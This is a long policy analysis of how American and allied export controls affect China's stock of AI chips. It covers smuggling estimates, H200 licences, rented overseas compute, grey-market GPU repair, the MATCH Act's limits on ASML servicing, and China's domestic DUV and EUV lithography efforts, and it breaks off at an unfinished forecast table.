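Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch added up the chips in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave 700,000. Its total is higher than Zakaria's 452,000 mainly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were B200s and B300s, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely.

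Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of known diversions. One is the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may not be in China.

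Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers would produce a gap like this if they declared a false destination when the servers left Malaysia.

### The H200 licences

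In late 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 and has more memory, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* lists two of the conditions: an outside laboratory had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff.

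Beijing was less keen. According to the newsletter AI Central, it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s but also told customs officers to block the chips. In April the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, although more companies had licences by then.

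ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

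According to Reuters' sources, by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped shipments to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation) to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to ship more. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason for the decision.

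These figures are hard to reconcile. $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. At an assumed price of $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000 chips. Nvidia may have booked the other sales in a different quarter or under a different country, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile.

If the stockpile is real, it has a third as much computing power as all the chips inside China, and Beijing is the one keeping it out. Chinese officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese chips and reserve H200s for training. Favoring Chinese chips is a sensible way to build up a domestic industry, but a government that feared its existing chips would soon wear out would be unlikely to leave 600,000 replacements in a warehouse.

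### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, American law did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's best chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or about 37,000 H100 equivalents. Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia.

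Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent in total. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that about 9 million H100e were available to rent worldwide, which is the most Chinese firms could be renting. Known deals come to about 670,000 H100e, and King thinks the true total is probably close to that.

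Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips, which need very fast links to each other during training, are all in the same building, and the engineers can be anywhere. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

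Just Security compares a chip seller to a generator seller, and a cloud company to an electric utility, which keeps control of the supply. A controller that wanted lasting influence would therefore rather rent chips to a rival than sell them.

The United States started using that influence on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second,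 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Most chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works only on operators who want more American chips. A cloud company that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will probably comply, while one that has already filled its building with chips for a single Chinese customer has less to lose. Small, unconnected sites could also stay under the threshold, though they would be more useful for answering users than for training a large model.

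### Repair without Nvidia

Nvidia usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It can't legally do this for restricted chips in China, so Chinese workshops repair them instead. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025, found about a dozen specialist firms. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before moving into AI chips in late 2024. It was fixing up to 500 AI chips a month and could test them in a room that held 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month.

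The larger firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) to repair a GPU, and the smaller one charged about 10% of the original selling price. An eight-chip H200 server cost around 2 million yuan on the grey market that autumn, or 250,000 yuan per chip, so repairing a chip cost less than a tenth as much as replacing it. The server's price has since tripled.

The workshops mostly work on H100s and A100s. They test software, repair fans, trace faults on circuit boards and in GPU memory, and replace broken parts. Reuters didn't report where the parts come from. Fans and most small components on a board are ordinary products, but a replacement processor or stack of high-bandwidth memory would have to come from another Nvidia chip or a smuggler. The supply of dead chips to strip for parts may limit how long repairs can keep the others running.

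Together, the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. By early 2025 China had about 575,000 A100s, A800s, H800s and smuggled chips, so the firms could repair 1.5% of them annually. Judging by operators' records elsewhere, about the same share would fail permanently each year. An American data centre would have counted some of the chips the firms receive as permanent losses.

People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and that failure rates were rising among chips that had run around the clock for years. That range is probably too short for chips overall, because repairers only see the ones that break. China bought 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s. If each needed repair every two to five years, workshops would have at least 87,000 to fix each year. A dozen firms as busy as the larger one could fix 72,000 a year, and most firms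 are probably smaller.

Customers pay thousands of dollars per repair to keep restricted Nvidia chips running, so they evidently think it is worthwhile. An Nvidia spokesperson, however, called running restricted products without the company's support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Losing that support has made breakdowns slower and more expensive to fix, but there is no sign that it has greatly shortened the chips' lives. Nobody has published the share of repairs that succeed or how long repaired chips last, which would be better evidence.

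### What tighter enforcement could close

Those who think the controls work point to the gap in computing power between the United States and China. King expects China to own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. IFP calculated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* concluded from visits to Chinese AI companies that shortages were holding them back, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese industry. Grey-market prices also suggest a shortage, because buyers wouldn't pay three times last year's price for an H200 server if smugglers could meet demand.

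CNAS argues that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls. Zakaria estimates that smuggled chips supply a quarter of the computing power inside China, and the top of Epoch AI's range is more than half. Both sides can be right, because King and IFP compare China with the United States, while CNAS looks at the chips that still reach China. The controls have helped keep China far behind, but they haven't stopped its stock from growing.

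Legal sales are the easiest channel to close, because Washington can end them whenever it likes. They brought about 400,000 H100e into China between October 2022 and the end of 2025, nearly as much as smuggling did. But Washington has had trouble sticking to a policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the agency that enforces the controls pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Placing conditions on sales is a poor substitute for refusing them, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China.

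Smuggling could be reduced a lot. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the United States budgets $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, requiring sellers to report when controlled chips change hands, and adding software that lets owners prove that a chip isn't in China. Proof of location would be particularly useful against front companies like those in the biggest cases, because they couldn't provide it for missing chips.

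Stopping most smuggling still wouldn't shrink China's stock. If 2% of the 1.8 million H100e in China failed each year, 36,000 new H100e a year would be enough to replace them. Enforcement would have to stop almost 90% of smuggling at the 2025 rate to bring the smuggled supply below 36,000, and Huawei's output alone would still be many times that amount. Better enforcement also can't recover chips already in China, where owning, selling and repairing them is legal.

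## ASML's machines in Chinese fabs and the MATCH Act

Huawei's output keeps China's stock of AI chips growing, and SMIC makes those chips using ASML's DUV machines. A controller that can't cut off the supply of chips could instead let the machines wear out, by refusing to sell new ones and withholding the parts, software and engineers that keep the old ones running. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to do this.

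### What a scanner needs

The machines that matter most are immersion scanners. A laser produces deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and lenses project an image of the circuit onto the wafer through a thin film of water, which allows a finer image than air would. The narrowest line a scanner can print in one pass is roughly

**line width = k₁ · λ / NA**

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. NA is 1.35 for an immersion scanner. The factor k₁ depends on the fab's process and in practice gets no lower than about 0.27, so the limit is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39 nanometres.

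A 7 nm process needs lines about half as wide as the narrowest that SMIC's scanners can print in one pass, so SMIC prints the densest layers in several passes. Each pass has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. A scanner that has drifted out of alignment can still expose wafers, but many of the chips on them won't work.

Keeping a scanner aligned takes constant work. Engineers replace parts in the light source, lenses and wafer stage on a schedule, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) from Huxiu, a Chinese business news site. They also recalibrate the machine regularly and update its software as the fab adjusts its process. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs, whose jobs include replacing exhausted lasers. The lasers come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese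 company. Chinese fabs handle much of the daily maintenance themselves but rely on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults and repair major components.

If this service lapsed, a fab's scanners would stand idle more often and more of the chips they printed would be faulty. As an illustration, suppose a wafer needs 40 passes and each pass leaves 99.5% of the chips intact. Counting only printing errors, 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%, of the chips survive. If poor calibration lowers the figure for each pass to 98%, only 45% survive. If breakdowns also cut the scanners' running time from 90% of the day to 70%, the fab makes 58% fewer good chips, even though none of its scanners has stopped for good. Errors compound with each pass, so a process with many passes would lose output early.

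### The machines in China and the Dutch licence rules

Chinese fabs had imported about 343 of ASML's immersion scanners by early 2026, according to the count in Huxiu. About 270 were the NXT:1980i model, 28 were the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and 45 were the NXT:1970i or older. The count is based on public import data, so some of the machines may have broken down or never been used. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. That figure probably refers to the same immersion scanners, since ASML has also sold China many simpler machines that print without water.

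Many of the scanners are nearly new. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At an assumed $75 million each, that would buy about 170 immersion scanners, half the total, although some of the money went to cheaper models. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to limit those two companies, which is why the debate has moved to servicing.

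China could buy so many because the Dutch government restricted exports in stages. In 2019, under American pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese fabs turned to DUV machines instead. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the most advanced of these, and on 7 September 2024 it added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. So almost four-fifths of the immersion scanners in China are models that needed no Dutch licence until that date. The government can still approve sales that require a licence. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan stops its companies from servicing machines in China's advanced fabs.

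### How long the machines would last without ASML

Nobody has tested how long a fleet of immersion scanners keeps working without its maker's support, and the published estimates conflict. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the scanners would be inoperable within a year. IO+ reports, without giving a source, that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs.

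ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, hire most of their field engineers for China locally. ChinaTalk expects those engineers to stay and work for the fabs at higher pay. The fabs would find it harder to replace the specialists ASML sends from abroad for some jobs.

Finding replacement parts is a bigger problem than finding people to maintain the machines. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement light sources, and unauthorised manufacturers already sell tool parts based on leaked designs. Nobody has shown that these substitutes can keep an immersion scanner accurate enough for 7 nm work. According to ChinaTalk, lithography is the one area where China has no good fallback, and losing ASML's machines might end China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

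A US ban on servicing provides a partial test of whether Chinese fabs can keep running without foreign toolmakers' support. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing their machines in China's advanced fabs. Ten months after the ban began, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, so those fabs evidently did not stop within a year of losing the American engineers. SMIC has since begun making Ascend dies in volume. The test is only partial because ASML kept servicing its scanners throughout, and the American companies mostly make tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Chinese etching and deposition tools are close to good enough for advanced chips.

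A decline over several years therefore seems more likely than a halt within one year. China could slow the decline further by stripping some scanners for parts to repair others, since about 270 of its 343 scanners are the same model.

AI chips alone would need surprisingly few scanners. On Epoch AI's assumptions about yield and packaging losses, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that it estimates for 2026 took roughly 54,000 wafers. Suppose, again, that each wafer needs 40 passes, and that a scanner completes 150 passes an hour for 70% of the year:

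54,000 × 40 ≈ 2.2 million passes a year

150 × 8,760 × 0.7 ≈ 920,000 passes per scanner

2.2 million / 920,000 ≈ 2.4 scanners

A production line would need more than this, because fabs dedicate particular scanners to particular layers, and CXMT needs some of its own for high-bandwidth memory. But even if yields fell to a tenth of their present level, the same calculation gives about 24 scanners. A government that put AI first could move the best scanners from phone processors and ordinary memory to AI chips, and repair them with parts from the rest. This would badly hurt the rest of the Chinese chip industry, and the fabs would still need enough etching and deposition tools for all the extra wafers.

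The loss of service would also have to cut output very steeply before China's stock of Ascends shrank. By Epoch AI's count, the 950s add about 540,000 H100e in 2026, while replacing failures would take 85,000 a year even at the pessimistic rate of 5%. Output would therefore have to fall by 84%, or by 94% at a failure rate of 2%. The 58% drop in the earlier example would only slow the stock's growth.

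### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and a similar Senate bill has sponsors from both parties. In its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban exports to China of all immersion scanners, along with equipment for cryogenic etching, for depositing cobalt, and for making the vertical connections through silicon that stacked memory needs. It would also ban exporting other chipmaking equipment to listed fabs and companies, and servicing the equipment already there.

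The bill defines servicing broadly. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote, as well as sharing good maintenance practices. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who talked a Chinese technician through a repair by phone would break the rule.

The restrictions would apply to any Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, and to any facility that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned or controlled. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt, which protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants. ASML would therefore keep sending engineers and spare parts to China, and some of the parts might end up in other fabs.

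The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies' machines, using a broader version of the rule it used to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Any amount of American content could bring a machine under US jurisdiction.

On 22 April, the committee considering the bill took up a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

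| | Introduced on 2 April | Substitute of 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to listed facilities | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, normally refused |
| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, no policy of refusal |
| Immersion scanners | All, by name | Through export-control categories |
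| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Press reports in the autumn still gave the deadline as 150 days. The change to servicing matters more, because a government that licenses the work could let ASML continue in China much as before. But the substitute also tells officials to consider DUV light sources, optics and lasers as possible separate chokepoints. ChinaTalk had asked whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers if ASML's engineers had to stay away, and controls on the components would restrict that supply.

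Both versions give China time to stockpile. Huawei had about 17 weeks' notice in 2020, while the substitute allows allies up to 300 days. Chinese customers accounted for 23% of ASML's €8.4 billion of machine sales in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they could receive about €5 billion of machines in 240 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Semafor reported that the White House opposed it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December.

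Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the defence bill text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December included it, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, told them that the bill's drafters had softened it. It would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. The House had not yet voted, so the Act was not law.

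### The arguments for and against

The sponsors argue that China can't yet make these machines and that the United States and its allies should use this advantage while it lasts. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Mast overstates the case, because the fabs already have the tools and China makes many of its less advanced chips without immersion scanners. John Moolenaar, another Republican sponsor, argues that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway, because Beijing will use the machines to build an industry that pushes foreign companies out.

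Fairness is another motive. American toolmakers stopped servicing China's advanced fabs in 2022, assuming that allied companies would soon have to do the same. Four years later, ASML and Tokyo Electron still earn money from this work.

The Dutch government's main objection is that it alone decides what Dutch companies may export, and it prefers to judge licences case by case. People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States was not the boss of Veldhoven, the town where ASML has its headquarters. Sjoerdsma also finds it inconsistent that Washington asks allies to stop selling machines while it lets Nvidia sell powerful AI chips to China, and the H200 licences support his complaint.

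The Netherlands accepts some export controls. It has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains. The Dutch government first plans to work with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the MATCH Act out of the defence bill. Germany has a direct interest because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. If this plan fails, Sjoerdsma intends to ask Washington not to enforce the Act.

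Fouquet argues that cutting off service would push Chinese fabs to build their own repair industry, which would remain if the policy changed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the Act would also speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). ASML has a financial interest in this argument, but it could still be right. As with rented chips, a company that maintains a machine keeps some influence over whoever uses it, and it can withdraw the service only once. If Chinese technicians could take over within a year or two, the controller would have given up that influence for a brief dip in output. Huawei's response to earlier controls suggests that China would at least try to take over the maintenance.

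But China has strong reasons to replace ASML whatever Congress does. It already pays for domestic scanners and repair firms, and even the threat of a ban gives it a reason to train engineers and stockpile lasers. A ban would increase demand for Chinese parts and services, but it would also deny Chinese engineers the training and advice they now get from ASML. Whether the ban is worth it depends on which effect is larger over the next few years, and nobody in the debate has published a measurement of either.

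### What the policy would cost each ally

Published estimates of ASML's losses vary because they count different things. IO+ reports that ASML's service revenue from China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and that up to $9 billion would be at risk if ASML lost all its Chinese sales. A more common estimate is a fall of 14% to 15% in revenue and 16% to 17% in operating profit. IO+ attributes this estimate to Dassen and says it covers a servicing ban alone, while Huxiu attributes it to Bank of America and says it covers a ban on both immersion scanners and servicing. Huxiu's version fits better, because the usual estimate of Chinese service revenue is only 3% or 4% of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

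American toolmakers would lose much less from a ban on servicing because they have already stopped that work in China's advanced fabs. The substitute also protects them in future, because it doesn't direct officials to impose controls on them that allied competitors don't face. Japan has several companies at risk, including Tokyo Electron, Gigaphoton and the scanner makers Nikon and Canon. Each government would have to withhold its own companies' parts and technicians, or Chinese fabs could turn to whichever supplier was left.

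China could retaliate by further restricting exports of critical raw materials, such as gallium or rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Shortages would hurt carmakers and other companies that earn nothing from chipmaking equipment, and those companies would complain to their governments. Under decrees that China issued this year, a foreign company that drops a Chinese customer because of another government's sanctions also risks severe punishment. ASML could then break American law by servicing a scanner, or Chinese law by refusing to. China can also choose which countries to punish, and it would make sense to start with the government most likely to give way.

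Allies have refused such demands before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to fail this way, because the United States has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years and a ban would threaten particular companies rather than Europe's energy supply. The Dutch also depend on American technology, some of it inside ASML's machines.

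The United States may be an unreliable member too. The White House opposed the bill in August, and the administration has allowed H200 sales to China. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the Act no more than it has to. Under the substitute text, a president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could approve service licences without new legislation.

A coalition that waits for machines to wear out has to hold together for as long as they last. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each have a 95% chance of keeping to the policy in any given year. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all three keep to it would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, over five years and 0.95³⁰, or 21%, over ten. In reality they affect each other. American pressure might keep the others in line, while one government's withdrawal would make it harder for the rest to justify their losses.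 The substitute tries to deal with the risk of withdrawal by requiring the United States to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally has materially weakened its rules.

The Act would expire after five years. Allies would have the first 240 days to comply, so the restrictions on servicing might apply for little more than four years unless Congress renewed them. If Chinese technicians could keep a few dozen scanners accurate for that long, ASML could legally resume servicing before the machines that matter most for AI had worn out.

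## China's own lithography machines

A controller can use lithography against China only while Chinese fabs depend on foreign scanners, and several Chinese companies are trying to end that dependence. Chinese toolmakers have come further in etching and deposition than in lithography, although much Chinese-made chipmaking equipment still contains Western components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools*. Lithography is harder because it combines optics, precision engineering, control systems and materials science, all at nanometre tolerances. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in June 2026.

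### How coarse light prints 7 nm chips

An immersion scanner exposes one small rectangle of the wafer at a time. Light shines through a mask, a glass plate that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. During each exposure the mask and the wafer slide in opposite directions, then the wafer moves to the next rectangle. A scanner that finishes 150 wafers an hour, with nearly a hundred rectangles on each, has about a quarter of a second per rectangle.

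SMIC's scanners can print lines 39 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 78 nanometres. On a 7 nm-class chip, the tightest wires repeat about every 40 nanometres. A fab can reach that spacing by printing every second line, etching those lines into the wafer, then coating the wafer again and printing the remaining lines in the gaps. But if the second image lands 3 nanometres off, the 20-nanometre gaps beside a wire become 17 on one side and 23 on the other, and a large enough error makes wires touch.

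Another method needs only one exposure to make the lines. The fab prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' sides. It then dissolves the ridges, which leaves two thin lines in place of each ridge. Doing this twice turns each ridge into four lines. These are close enough together for a 5 nm-class chip, whose tightest wires repeat about every 28 nanometres. The spacing depends on the film's thickness, which is easier to control than the position of an image. But the method produces only parallel lines, so the fab needs several more exposures to cut them into circuits.

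Using these techniques, SMIC has packed transistor gates more tightly than Intel does in its 18A processors, though far less efficiently than a fab with EUV could, according to *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026). SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm-class chips but apparently hasn't reached a viable yield. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI's figures.

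Making denser chips without EUV can reduce a fab's total output. Suppose, for illustration, that a denser process needs 60 passes per wafer instead of 40. Each scanner then finishes a third fewer wafers. If each pass leaves 99.5% of the chips intact, 74% survive printing instead of 82%. Together, these losses cut the scanner's output of usable silicon by 40%. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, which wouldn't make up for the loss. A rival that mainly wanted to replace failed chips might do better to keep its current process.

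### Why EUV took ASML two decades

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, as TechPowerUp notes, about a fourteenth of the wavelength in immersion scanners. ASML's standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, much lower than an immersion scanner's 1.35, but the shorter wavelength more than makes up for it. With k₁ at 0.32, the narrowest line is

0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nanometres

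One EUV exposure can therefore do most of what takes quadruple patterning with DUV.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of dozens of extremely thin layers, and even a very good one reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, counting the mask, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹), so the source must be very bright to expose wafers at a useful speed.

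The machine makes EUV light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which heats the tin into a plasma at about 200,000°C. The plasma also scatters tin that can dirty the mirrors. The mirrors take months to produce, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for volume production in 2017. Some of the delay came from dead ends, such as trying xenon before tin. Much of it came from turning a machine that could print a chip into one that could print thousands of wafers a week at a profit. ASML had to do this work inside its customers' fabs, and TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to keep the programme going.

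### The first Chinese immersion scanners

SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with ties to Huawei, since September 2025. In July 2026, news came that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun producing immersion scanners in series. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), Aishengna has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, the older of China's main scanner makers. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as its first customers.

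ASML expects to ship 130 immersion scanners in 2026 and plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). At that rate, it would still make about eight times as many that year as Aishengna. The Chinese machines are also less precise and less reliable, and qualifying one on a production line can take months.

China's lithography machines also use foreign parts. Some critical ones come from Japan, and *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If Yuliangsheng takes the lenses out of older ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine uses up a foreign one, and the programme won't add much to China's total number of machines until a Chinese company can make the lenses.

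China has a long record of scanners that fabs never used. SMEE built a prototype machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost none. In late 2023 it introduced a 28 nm machine, which its website still doesn't list. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says that rumours of Chinese advances, including claims of 5 nm capability, have proved false.

Fabs had good reason to avoid domestic scanners, because ASML's gave them better yields and finished more wafers. Huawei now seems to be changing that. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was investing in lithography suppliers, helping them get their machines into fabs, and testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on its own production lines. The testing matters more than another prototype would, because toolmakers find most of their machines' faults by running real wafers. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier, the company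 Yuliangsheng came out of.

### The EUV prototype and the 15-watt light source

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. A team of former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered ASML's design. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but as of that report it had not made a working chip. It contains parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its optics are its main weakness. The government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

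Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV machines. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026) reported that Yu also acknowledged the country still relied on DUV. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) noted that there was no timetable.

The same month, Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex drew attention with an EUV light source whose parts it says are 90% Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. That estimate came from staff at the exhibition, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, and it covers only the light source. A scanner also needs mirrors, stages and software.

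Judging by its published specifications, Langdao's light source is far from ready for a chip factory. It is driven by a 1,000-watt laser and converts a little over 2% of that power into EUV light, which gives roughly 20 watts at best. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). With the same optics and the same dose of light, a 15-watt source would expose wafers about 17 times more slowly than a 250-watt one. To reach 250 watts at 2% efficiency, Langdao would need a laser more than 12 times as powerful. Fabs also run all year, while Langdao promises just over 100 hours of continuous operation, or about four days.

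Experts in South Korea, which has two of the world's largest chipmakers, were unimpressed. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, says such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University thinks state-funded projects also need results to show. Either motive would lead companies to publicise prototypes early, but the builders of the Shenzhen machine tried to keep it secret.

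### When China could do without ASML

Published forecasts for Chinese immersion scanners range from about 2028 to the late 2030s. The Swiss bank UBS made the earliest forecast after studying patents, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
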